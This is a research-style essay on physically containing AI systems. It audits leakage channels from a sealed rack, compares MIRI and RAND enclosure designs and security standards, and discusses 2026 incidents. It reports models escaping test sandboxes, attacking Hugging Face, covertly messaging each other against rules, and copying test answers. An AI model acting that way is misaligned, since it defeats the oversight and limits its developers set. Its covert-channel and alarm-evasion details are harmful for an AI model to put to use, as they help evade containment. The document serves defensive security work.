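The total cannot fall below the rate of the widest opening, however much the owner spends on the others. In this audit, observation and servicing account for 91 per cent of the remaining total, so perfect treatment of the other openings would lower it by only 9 per cent.

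| Further change | New total |
|---|---|
| Halve the rate through the power cables | 3,300 bit/s |
| Hide the water temperature completely | 3,400 bit/s |
| Replace the transcript with a 32-bit report every hour | 2,800 bit/s |
| Stop drives leaving at visits | 900 bit/s |
| Make both of the last two changes | 320 bit/s |

Once the owner has made both changes, the power cables account for about three quarters of the total, and better filters become worth buying.

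An owner can also narrow observation less drastically. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside can carry out. They also suggest processing a model's output before it leaves, for instance by combining results or removing the reasoning text many models write before they answer, though that text may be what overseers most want to read.

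The opening for servicing is harder to narrow by searching people, because a terabyte memory card is the size of a fingernail. Encrypting the drives protects the weights if a known drive gets out, but someone could plant another drive that holds an unencrypted copy of them.

The total of 3,400 bit/s is just under the limit, but it is misleading because 2,500 bit/s of it is an average for servicing, which leaks nothing in most years and the entire model in a bad one. If each visit has a one per cent chance of leaking the model, the chance over ten visits is almost one in ten. The other openings together carry about 900 bit/s and would need forty years to leak the compressed weights. The auditor should therefore report the steady rate, which passes comfortably, separately from the risk per visit, which the owner still has to reduce.

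None of this would protect a short secret, because even at 320 bit/s a 256-bit key leaks in less than a second. It is cheaper to keep such a key in a separate security module outside the enclosure than to reduce leakage from a 130 kW rack enough to hold the key safely.

Incoming information needs a separate table, where servicing also matters. A yearly one-gigabyte software update averages 250 bit/s, compared with 1 bit/s for the mains-voltage signal described earlier.

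### The order of work

The audit starts with an inventory of the openings. Drawings for a shielded room should list every filter, pipe and metal tube that passes through the wall, with its position and size. The auditor then walks around the enclosure looking for anything the drawings leave out, such as a drain, a fire-alarm wire or an empty conduit for a future cable.

The owner then treats the openings in order, starting with the widest. The exception is a cable that nobody needs, which the owner can remove without ranking it because removal takes almost no effort. After each treatment, the auditor ranks the remaining openings again.

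Once the treatments are in place, the auditor replaces the calculated figures in the table with measured ones, starting with those where an error would do the most damage. In this audit, the water gap comes first, followed by the noise on the power cables. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues also requires organisations to test whether data can get out past their defences, though each organisation decides how often.

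Some faults exist only between scheduled inspections. Suppose a technician runs a temporary cable through the door on one day in ten and removes it before each scheduled inspection. Twelve surprise inspections a year would have a 72 per cent chance of finding the cable at least once.

Inspectors can't watch everything all the time, so for a data centre under a treaty, Cankaya would have them continuously monitor who goes in, which devices they touch, the cabling of the monitoring equipment, the outer perimeter, and suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. They would randomly check seals, where devices came from, and whether the sensors still work as specified. Inspectors would never fully trust a chip made by the other side, even after examining it.

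Cankaya also points out that an attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the defences. Publishing the exact layout of an enclosure makes such a copy easier to build.

The owner should also decide before the run how to respond to each alarm, because once one has gone off, people will be tempted to blame a malfunction and carry on. As Cankaya notes, a mismatch in the records does not show whether somebody cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software made a mistake.

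Every change to the enclosure requires repeating part of the audit. A new pump requires another test of flow and vibration. New firmware may restore variable fan speeds or change how the rack draws power. When a new cable is installed, the owner should add it to the inventory the same day and do a radio scan of the wall around it.

### When one measure weakens another

Metal parts can carry a signal around a filter. Suppose a filter weakens a signal in the power cable by 100 dB, but the rack's metal frame touches a coolant pipe that carries the same signal out only 60 dB weaker. The power that gets out by the two routes adds up:

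10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The enclosure as a whole therefore provides 60 dB. Replacing the filter with one rated at 140 dB would still leave 60 dB.

MIRI would avoid this by breaking electrical contact between the racks and the enclosure. An unbroken metal pipe from the rack to the wall would reconnect the two, so the pipe needs to include a length of insulating hose.

A sprinkler pipe that is kept full of water can also carry sound and voltage past the gap in the coolant. A dry system, which admits water only after a fire alarm, avoids this as long as its metal pipe has an insulating section.

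An antenna that detects hidden radios needs power and a way to raise an alarm, but an unfiltered cable through the wall could carry out the same signals the antenna is there to detect. The installer should power the antenna from the filtered supply inside the enclosure. The alarm can be a lamp that stays on once triggered, with its light carried out through a thin fibre in a narrow metal tube.

Noise sources and jammers meant to hide signals from outsiders can also hide faults from the auditor. The auditor should switch them off while measuring filters and shields, then check that they are on again before leaving.

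### MIRI's design for eight racks

The MIRI study from May 2026 combines most of these measures in one design. The design encloses a group of eight racks in a sheet-metal box that covers at least five of the six faces. If the box leaves the floor uncovered, metal sheets under the racks may be enough. Cables, water and air pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. Inside the box, more metal sheets separate neighbouring racks. The design also includes the jammers, listening antennas, power filters, monitored noise, falling water and surprise inspections described earlier.

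The design also covers optical fibres, which monitors would already watch for ordinary data. An altered server could send extra light at a wavelength the monitors don't watch, or hide a message in the timing of normal pulses. The study's surest defence is to convert each signal to electricity at the boundary and then generate new light, so that none of the server's own light leaves.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000, which is roughly $4,000 to $19,000 per rack, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of an assumed rack price of $4 million. MIRI assumes the parts are mass-produced for AI data centres worldwide, so a laboratory ordering one set would probably pay more.

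The estimate also looks too low for racks that train large models across several groups. A group used only to answer users needs a handful of light converters. Training may need hundreds, which MIRI expects to cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. One per cent of the price of eight racks is $320,000, more than twice the top of the estimate.

Guarding and inspection may cost more than the enclosure, and the study predicts that they will. A guard post staffed day and night takes about five guards, who would cost $400,000 a year at $80,000 each.

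The three-week study produced no prototype, and it recommends that anyone considering such a design first build one and have a team try to defeat it.

The design also assumes that an adversary loses if caught even once, but the risk of being caught may not deter an AI system. If the system ignored the sensor and sent as strongly as possible through planted modems, the filters alone would allow up to 530 kbit/s through eight cables. Even if an alarm cut the power after a tenth of a second, up to 53,000 bits, or about three pages of text, could get out. Software sending at 1 kbit/s would send only 100 bits in that time. The design suits an AI enclosure much better if the owner adds an automatic cut-off and inspects the hardware.

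If time were short, MIRI would start with radio and the power cables, because stock hardware can send signals through both. That order makes sense when separate monitors already cover the data links. A laboratory building its own enclosure should deal with the management ports, the log link and visits first.

### RAND's purpose-built facility

In August 2026, RAND proposed a new building, rather than additions to an existing one, to protect models from the most capable states. The design would include the separate parts, data diodes and formally verified protocols described earlier. It would also limit equipment to the features it needs and extend mathematical proof to the most critical components.

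In the rack audit, these measures would mainly narrow the log link. They would also reduce servicing, because restricting physical access means fewer people go in, and fixed software needs fewer updates. RAND's approach is therefore strongest on the two openings that account for most of the rack's total.

A proof that a protocol releases only 32 bits an hour does not cover information that could leak through the current in the power cable. Data diodes and partitioned software would not reduce that leak, so a builder would also need measures like MIRI's for power, coolant and radio. The two designs complement each other, but nobody has combined them.

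RAND considers the technology ready but recommends that developers start on detailed design and prototypes. Individual components can be proven before anyone has shown that the whole building works.

### What the rules require at each entry

Two sets of rules cover what a builder should do where utilities pass through the wall. The first is the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The second is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), which supports ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for sensitive intelligence.

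| Entry | Draft SL5 standard | ICD 705 specification |
|---|---|---|
| Every utility | The wall must stay intact around it | As few openings as possible. Utilities for other rooms may not pass through without approval |
| Power | Dedicated conditioning, so that outsiders can't analyse the current | Should enter at a single point |
| Metal pipes | No separate rule | An insulating break or earthing, where a certified specialist recommends it |
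| Air ducts | No separate rule | Sound protection, plus bars or a grille in large ducts and a hatch for inspecting them |
| Spare conduits | No separate rule | Sound-absorbing filling and a cap |
| Data | A hardware limit on data leaving the area with the weights, and protected conduit outside the secure zone | Countermeasures for metal cables, where a certified specialist recommends them |
| People | Interlocking doors, and two cleared people present at all times | One main door, with an approved lock and access control |

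These rules would improve the rack's enclosure, particularly the single entry for power and the ban on pipes that serve other rooms. But the ICD 705 specification is designed to stop people from getting in and conversations and stray signals from getting out, and its rules for openings set no limit in bits per second. It requires bars in most ducts larger than 96 square inches (about 620 cm²), and an air-cooled rack's 2 m² duct is over thirty times that size. Bars would stop someone from climbing in but would block very little sound.

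The same specification warns buyers that products advertised as meeting the standard may not pass without changes. A 2021 revision by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center modified a chapter on space for staff from allied countries. NAVFAC (2024), the US Navy's construction command, listed a July 2021 edition as current. It also listed a 2023 Navy directive that requires radio countermeasures in new secure rooms of this kind.

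ICD 705 construction alone doesn't provide the 100 dB in the audit table. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, reaching the NSA 94-106 specification requires shielding on all six sides, better doors, filters and properly treated openings. An owner who copies MIRI's five-sided box therefore shouldn't count on 100 dB.

The draft SL5 standard requires systems that process protected models to be housed in racks that meet NSA 94-106, but lists the amount of shielding as an open question. It also leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several secure areas share, and whether the area holding the weights needs its own rack, room or building. The draft leaves measures aimed specifically at a misaligned AI to later versions, which is an important gap for an AI enclosure.

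Some of the draft's rules may also conflict with MIRI's design. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from secure areas, while MIRI's design relies on jammers, listening equipment and tamper-evident cameras. A builder who wants to follow both would need an exception for security equipment and a strict limit on what each device can send out.

### What still needs a test

Engineers have tested some of the parts. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, from In Compliance Magazine, describes two secure facilities. One was designed to meet NSA 94-106, and its shielding was measured by the IEEE 299 procedure. The other had filters on its power and building-management lines and shielded openings for air and plumbing. These measurements show how engineers can test a finished room, but we can't use either facility to answer the question for a sealed rack using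 130 kW.

No published design has yet shown by test:

- how much sound and voltage crosses a gap of falling water at 3.1 litres a second
- whether a monitor can subtract noise accurately enough on a high-voltage power cable
- how much a shield around a working AI rack still blocks after a year of visits
- the combined capacity of all the openings while the rack is running

According to MATS, a research training programme, the team behind the SL5 draft is building mock data centres in coordination with leading AI laboratories. Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), an initial public draft from July, analyses threats and security gaps and offers basic recommendations.

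A useful first trial would give one team control of all the software on an enclosed rack and give a second team, outside, the best available instruments. The teams could agree on a code beforehand and would have thirty days to get a random 256-bit number across the boundary without using the log link. If they succeeded, the owner would learn which row of the audit table was wrong. A failure would show only that those teams could not do it with those instruments, and the result would no longer apply once somebody changed the enclosure.

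## Whether narrower openings change the outcome

An enclosure could keep the 256-bit number inside for all thirty days and still not make anyone safer. Some critics doubt that a designer can find every way out. Others think that a system dangerous enough to need such an enclosure is too dangerous to run. Cohen argued about both points with a commenter in 2019, and events in 2026 have since added new evidence.

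### An energy budget as a limit

According to Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton doubts that people can keep control of very intelligent systems by "just outthinking them so they can't escape". Cohen answers that a designer doesn't have to outthink the system if they can prove that something is physically impossible, because the system's intelligence then makes no difference.

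His proof would start from energy. Whatever code or frequency a sender uses, a receiver at room temperature needs at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules to pick one bit out of the natural noise, the same as Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. In an eight-hour session, the person and the workstation in the small case give off 14.4 million joules, which could carry at most

14.4 × 10⁶ / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ bits

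To reduce that to a single bit, the layers would have to weaken every possible signal by about 277 dB, or the designer would have to add noise to make up the difference. A thin steel sheet easily weakens radio signals this much but not slow magnetic fields, so the designer still needs a reliable figure for each kind of signal. Cohen had not done the calculation, though he guessed that the random motion of warm matter would add enough noise for gravitational waves.

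The argument is weaker for the rack. All of its 130 kW has to leave through the coolant, so nobody can weaken that flow by 277 dB. The stirred tank and the dummy load hide the signal instead, and they work only if people build and maintain them properly.

A sender can also use somebody else's energy. In 1952 American technicians found a listening device with no power supply in the US ambassador's residence in Moscow. Soviet listeners aimed a radio beam at it and picked up what came back. A computer that varies its draw from the mains does something similar, because the power station supplies the energy for the signal. Cohen's bound therefore suits a small battery-powered machine inside a closed metal shell much better than it suits a rack with eight power cables.

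### Channels that nobody knows about

The commenter objected that a proof can only show that something is impossible under some model of physics, and a superintelligent AI might understand physics better than the people who wrote the proof. The commenter gave the example of the Alcubierre drive, a theoretical design for travelling faster than light. If the drive turned out to be possible, an AI could use it to leave any room.

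Cohen replied that a designer can still judge how likely such a surprise is. He thought it extremely likely that a person or a computer, alone and with a reasonable limit on energy and power, could send information only by the means he had listed: light, gravitational waves and moving matter. If scientists found another, he would shut the system down or change the room.

Cohen had also suggested that an unknown signal would do no harm, because nobody outside would know how to detect it. The commenter pointed out that such a signal might still move matter or spill over into a familiar channel, and Cohen admitted he had been hasty.

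The known physics of exotic signals mostly supports Cohen. In 2012 a team at the US physics laboratory Fermilab sent a message at 0.1 bit/s through 240 metres of earth using neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. The team needed a particle accelerator more than three kilometres around to send it and a detector of about 170 tonnes to receive it. A workstation has no comparable equipment. An undiscovered effect at low energy is still possible, but physicists have long run precise experiments at everyday energies and would probably have noticed a strong one.

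A familiar signal on an unexpected path is a more likely surprise. Roman Yampolskiy, who applied Lampson's problem to AI, gives the example of a system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. In experiments, fans, memory chips and power supplies have all carried data using physics that was already well known when Cohen wrote his list. Cohen's proof would cover such a path only if the designer's figures for the walls were right everywhere, including at a recently worn-out door seal.

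### Unsafe systems and useful ones

The commenter also objected more broadly that an AI that is not safe with arbitrarily large amounts of power "is not safe, full stop", and that building a box to hold it is a bad idea. The best argument for this view is that an enclosure limits what a system can do without changing what it would do if it had the chance. A system may behave well in an enclosure only because it has no opportunity to do anything else, and its owner may then release it.

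That is a good reason not to treat a run without incident as proof of safety. But using it to rule out enclosures assumes that developers already know which systems are safe. Babcock and colleagues want containment because developers have to run a system to find out whether it is safe.

The commenter also argued that either the AI doesn't want to get out, so the box needn't be secure, or it can't get out, so it needn't be safe but won't be very useful. The commenter thought BoMAI, the algorithm in Cohen's room, was in the first group. BoMAI's only goal is the reward that the operator types in, so the walls only need to make breaking out harder than manipulating the operator, which the two vacuums probably do.

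An imperfect enclosure is worth having because the owner doesn't know whether the system would try to escape. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it tries, and a 10 per cent chance that the enclosure fails when it does, the enclosure cuts the chance of escape from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. But if the owner trusts the enclosure enough to run a riskier system, with a 50 per cent chance of trying, the chance of escape rises to 5 per cent. A more capable system would also be better at finding faults, so the 10 per cent failure rate wouldn't hold for every system.

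Narrowing an enclosure's openings makes the model less useful only when the owner narrows the intended channels, such as screens and logs. The trade-off between containment and usefulness is therefore a reason to think carefully about those channels, but it doesn't count against narrowing the openings for power and cooling.

### How models reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models were working in sandboxes, in this case virtual computers in the cloud. The models got out over the network, through a service that supplied them with software.

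Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler fault, a misconfiguration that left models with internet access when Anthropic had told them they had none. Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, so an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one.

Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* lists similar disclosures by Meta and Google. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports another case, in which a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI got around the limits of a test environment and copied answers from GitHub.

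These models reached outside systems through ordinary network connections, not through power lines or heat, which supports starting an audit with the fastest connection. The cases provide almost no evidence about how well physical defences work, because none involved a physically sealed computer and a model with a fast network connection doesn't need a slower channel. Network logs also wouldn't record a signal in a power cable, so someone would have to look for it separately.

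One part of OpenAI's account does bear on covert channels. The company had not allowed many of its agents (copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves) to communicate with each other, but they began leaving each other messages in the service that supplied their software. This is very close to what Lampson described in 1973. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service for other reasons and wiped the messages without realising their importance. By 8 July the agents had found another way to post messages.

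This shows that current models will sometimes turn a path built for another purpose into a channel, and find another when that one is closed. They did this in software, and nobody has reported a model doing it with a power supply or a fan outside an experiment designed to produce it. But the agents also acted as receivers for one another. If an owner encloses several machines, each could pick up signals from the others, so they shouldn't share a coolant loop or an unfiltered power feed.

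The case also weakens one half of the commenter's dilemma. According to OpenAI, the agents were mainly looking for answers to a difficult test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. A system with no general goal of leaving its enclosure may still go outside it when it can't finish its work within it.

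### What delay is worth

In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy thinks that secure, long-term confinement is unlikely but hopes that restrictions will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

For a large model's weights, delaying theft can be almost as good as preventing it, because a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. If the trillion-parameter weights had to stay inside for two years instead of ten, the leakage limit would rise from 3,600 to about 18,000 bit/s.

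Delay also gives people time to notice a leak. OpenAI's agents left their first message on 12 May, and the alert that led the company to uncover the affair came 68 days later, on 19 July. Over 68 days, a 5 kbit/s leak would carry out 29 billion bits, about a third of the 70-billion-parameter model after compression to 1.15 bits per weight.

A short secret such as a key gets no such delay.

The time also helps little if nobody uses it. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that engineers will need years to make computer security good enough for robust containment, and that AI will advance much faster than that unless developers deliberately slow down. Physical defences have some advantage because filters and steel sheet are already on sale and contain no software to break into, but engineers still have to test them together on a working rack.

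### The October 2026 letter

A group of scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* on 13 October 2026. They asked organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models (those able to carry out cyberattacks) to adopt strong containment immediately and to air-gap such models by default at first. They argued that nobody can yet predict these models' actions well, and that without immediate changes future incidents will do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

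An early copy listed 420 signatories, including Hinton and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Two days later, dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 from 34 countries, and named Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. InfoCom counted 499 by 19 October. Many of the signatories work on computer security, including the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh.

A model can't serve customers over the internet from behind an air gap, so requiring one by default would be expensive for the companies that sell access. The letter proposes an international body to set standards for safer ways of connecting models that serve customers online. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make the failures public.

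Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that he sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures. In an interview published twelve days before the letter, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said the incidents were "totally preventable" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do.

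Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, also holds developers responsible in The Indian Express report *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. She argues that calling an agent reckless is a category error, and that its deceptive behaviour is evidence of how well the developer tested and contained it. In the same report, Bengio calls the Hugging Face attack a wake-up call about systems that are willing to cheat and deceive.

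Anthropic's incidents fit LeCun's description fairly well. The models were told to break into a target but not where to stop looking, and the company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (alignment means making a model's aims match its developers'). OpenAI's case fits less well. One of its agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the company says its models' actions conflicted with the goals of their tasks.

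Both sides want better containment, and the letter itself accepts that stronger sandboxes could have prevented the incidents. They disagree about whether better containment would be enough. If bad engineering is the whole explanation, disconnecting the network properly should largely solve the problem. If models also work around limits when a task is hard enough, some may try whatever paths remain once the network is gone, such as the power cable and the coolant. The cases so far can't settle this, because a network was available in all of them.

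### What an air gap leaves open

The letter describes air-gapping as "disconnecting from the internet", which is less than cutting every network link. OpenAI's agents also took control of a group of the company's own research computers, and an internet cut-off alone might not have prevented that. An owner who wants an air gap should specify that no network link may cross the enclosure's boundary.

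Even that stricter version does little about the four needs:

| Need | What a full air gap changes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Nothing | The power cable and its earth conductor |
| Heat | Disconnects a networked cooling controller | Temperature, sound and voltage in the coolant |
| Observation | Ends remote access and live logs | Screens, disks and what readers remember |
| Servicing | Ends remote repairs and downloads | The door, which has to open more often |

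Narrower openings make servicing harder. OpenAI's sandboxes fetched software over the network when a model needed it, but an air-gapped machine needs a complete software library before the run starts. Someone has to carry that library in on a disk, and the disk, like any other part, should then stay inside.

An air gap also makes it harder to monitor the models. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped reveal the open connection sooner, and OpenAI is devoting more computing power to monitoring what its models write as they reason. dpa-AFX reports more than 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case. At 280 bit/s for each transcript, sending out everything they wrote would take about 340 kbit/s, more than ninety times the rack's leakage limit of 3,600 bit/s, so monitoring on that scale would need an analyser inside the boundary.
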